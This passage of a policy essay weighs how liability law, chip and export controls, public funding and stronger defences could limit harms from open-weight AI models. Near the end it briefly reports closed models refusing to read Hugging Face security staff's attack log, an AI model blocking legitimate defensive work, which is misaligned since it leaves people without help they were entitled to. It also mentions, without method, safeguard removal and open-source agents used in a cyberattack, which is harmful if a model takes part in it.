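Liability gives companies a reason to care which model they use. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. A company that sold a medical tool built on a free model would therefore have good reason to test the model or buy one that somebody else had tested.

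This could reduce accidents in the unassured tier without restricting downloads, but it would do very little about misuse. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to a scam. The scammer already owes the victim that money but is hard to find.

Holding only the deployer liable could also lead to the backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game, if the developer earned money from the deployer's product and left the safety work to the deployer. A deployer that pays for a model could demand in its contract that the developer share the liability, but a firm that downloads a model for free usually has no such contract to negotiate.

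Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a developer should be liable when someone else removes its model's safeguards and uses the model to commit a crime. Always holding developers liable would deter most of them from publishing weights, even for models that do far more good than harm, while never holding them liable would let them ignore dangers they knew about. A middle course would be to hold a developer liable only if it skipped reasonable tests or released the model despite a bad result. Courts would then need a standard for reasonable tests, which a framework like Tse and colleagues' could supply.

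A rule could instead give the developer's duties to the person who changes a model, though the EU's version doesn't cover people who only remove safeguards.

### Chips and cloud computing

The US can make it harder for Moonshot to get the chips it uses, though it can't tell the company what to publish. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad to get around earlier controls on imports.

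*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If the gap went from six months to twelve, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That might give defenders about three more months, unless another developer released a similar model first.

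Chip controls don't make any model safer. They can't affect weights already public, and GLM-5.3 can run on Chinese Ascend chips as well as American ones. Chip controls might even encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve customers and train their next models with the few chips they have. A company in that position can publish its weights and let others run the model. Tighter controls could therefore lead to fewer dangerous models but leave a larger share of them outside their developers' control.

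Export controls on chips still have support in Washington. In early December, Congress was considering stricter ones in its annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

### Paying for safer open models

Many users choose open models because they are cheap, private or easy to adapt, and would happily use a safer one that was just as good. A government could fund independent tests of popular open models, or pay a developer to filter dangerous biology out of the training data.

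In the earlier invented example, 150 unassured uses at a harm of 12 each caused 1,800 units of harm. If a third of those uses moved to a publicly funded model with a harm of 5, the total would fall by 350. But anyone who wanted an uncensored model would keep using one, and the users who switched would mostly be careful ones, so the real fall would probably be smaller.

Public funding is therefore best at preventing accidents. It doesn't force anyone to do anything, so people who oppose restrictions on open models can support it. But the funder would have to keep paying, because a model that was competitive in January could be obsolete by autumn.

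### Making attacks less harmful

Stronger defences work against every model, including those regulators don't know about. Tse and colleagues' examples include better computer security, teaching people to recognise manipulation, and requiring DNA manufacturers to check orders for dangerous sequences. A manufacturer can refuse to make part of a virus whichever model helped the customer design the order.

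In the formula for total risk, a defence that halves an attack's chance of success halves the harm from that attack in both tiers. Misusers don't cancel this gain by switching models, though they can cancel the gain from safeguards on a single closed model. Some countries have no option other than such defences. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Taiwan couldn't have prevented the attack by regulating its own AI developers.

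The best place to defend against fake sexual images may be the sites that spread them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal limits the damage but can't undo it, because the victim's classmates may already have seen the picture.

Defences also take time and money. A hospital can't replace all of its old machines in the few months between the release of a closed model and an open one. Open models help defenders too, and Tse and colleagues say the overall effect depends on whether defences improve faster than the models do.

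### What the rules cover now

The EU has the broadest law, but its duties for developers and deployers take effect at different times. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). So for now, the EU has something like a floor for developers alone. In Laufer and colleagues' example with three firms, a floor for developers alone made every product slightly safer, but less so than floors for both developers and deployers.

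A safety clause like Z.ai's could cause a developer to lose the exemption for open models under EU law. The European Commission's guidelines say that a licence isn't open-source if it requires some users to get separate permission because of their size, and making large hosts pass a safety review might count as such a requirement.

#### China

China regulates AI more strictly at home than abroad. Webster describes the country's regulation of AI services hosted in China as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring, but those rules don't help a German hospital that downloads a Chinese model. A standards committee has also urged developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and warn users about risks, but its advice isn't binding.

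In October 2026, China proposed banning or restricting the export of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology itself or installed it on servers abroad.

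Some exporters have had to register in advance since October 16, according to *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by October 22. China's draft controls would exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). No final list had taken effect by early December.

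The draft is stricter about weights than about hosted services, which makes sense for safety too, because a host can monitor a service. The draft would also give officials a chance to stop a dangerous model before anyone could download it. But its main purpose is to protect Chinese technology and national security, so a model could pass such a review and still help criminals in other countries.

#### The United States

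The US relies mostly on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Several of these companies have published open models, so the Accord could lead to better evidence about some of those models. It doesn't include Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek.

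US export law generally doesn't control technology that its owner has published, so it is hard to apply to open weights. A January 2025 rule on exporting model weights left out open-weight models for that reason, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was possible only because its models were closed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the order required a licence to give any foreigner access. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

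Other proposals target Chinese models. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would in most cases stop federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival countries. That could protect the government's data, but it wouldn't affect scammers or private hospitals. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models more generally.

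### Can any of this bind foreign developers?

Restrictions in one country may send users to models from another. Lawfare points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US order against Anthropic, and advertised that anyone could download it anywhere. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order gave customers a reason to prefer these models, though it can't have caused their release, because training such a model takes more than a day or two. Just Security, a publication on law and security, argues that export controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed when people all over the world are building on open models.

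This objection is strong against rules that cover only developers, but much weaker against rules for hosts and deployers, who have to obey the law where they do business. If a country required cloud companies to test and filter the models they offered, a hospital that used GLM-5.3 through one of them would benefit even if Z.ai ignored the rule. Such rules would still not reach people who run their own copies and don't care about the law.

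Reaching them would take cooperation from China, which Webster thinks is possible. The Chinese government could have stopped its companies from publishing weights but let them release models up to Kimi K3, so officials evidently considered the risk acceptable. Open releases also bring China goodwill, customers for its cloud companies and a way to undercut expensive American rivals. But when Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech, he also called for security and control. Webster thinks officials could change their minds if open models became a serious cyber threat to China itself. A shared limit on a few of the most dangerous abilities therefore seems more achievable than a general agreement on open models.

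Another objection is that safety rules protect big companies from competition. If tests cost $3 million per model, testing one model would take 30% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.006% for one that earns $50 billion. The solution is to base the floor on what a model can do, as the definition at the start of this section does. Most small developers make models that are far too weak to need expensive tests, and a government could pay for the tests when a small developer's model does need them.

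That doesn't fully answer the objection. If a floor kept the most capable models from being published, the few companies that could build them would also decide who may use them and for what. Hugging Face's security staff, who used an open model after closed ones refused to read their attack log, would have had no alternative.
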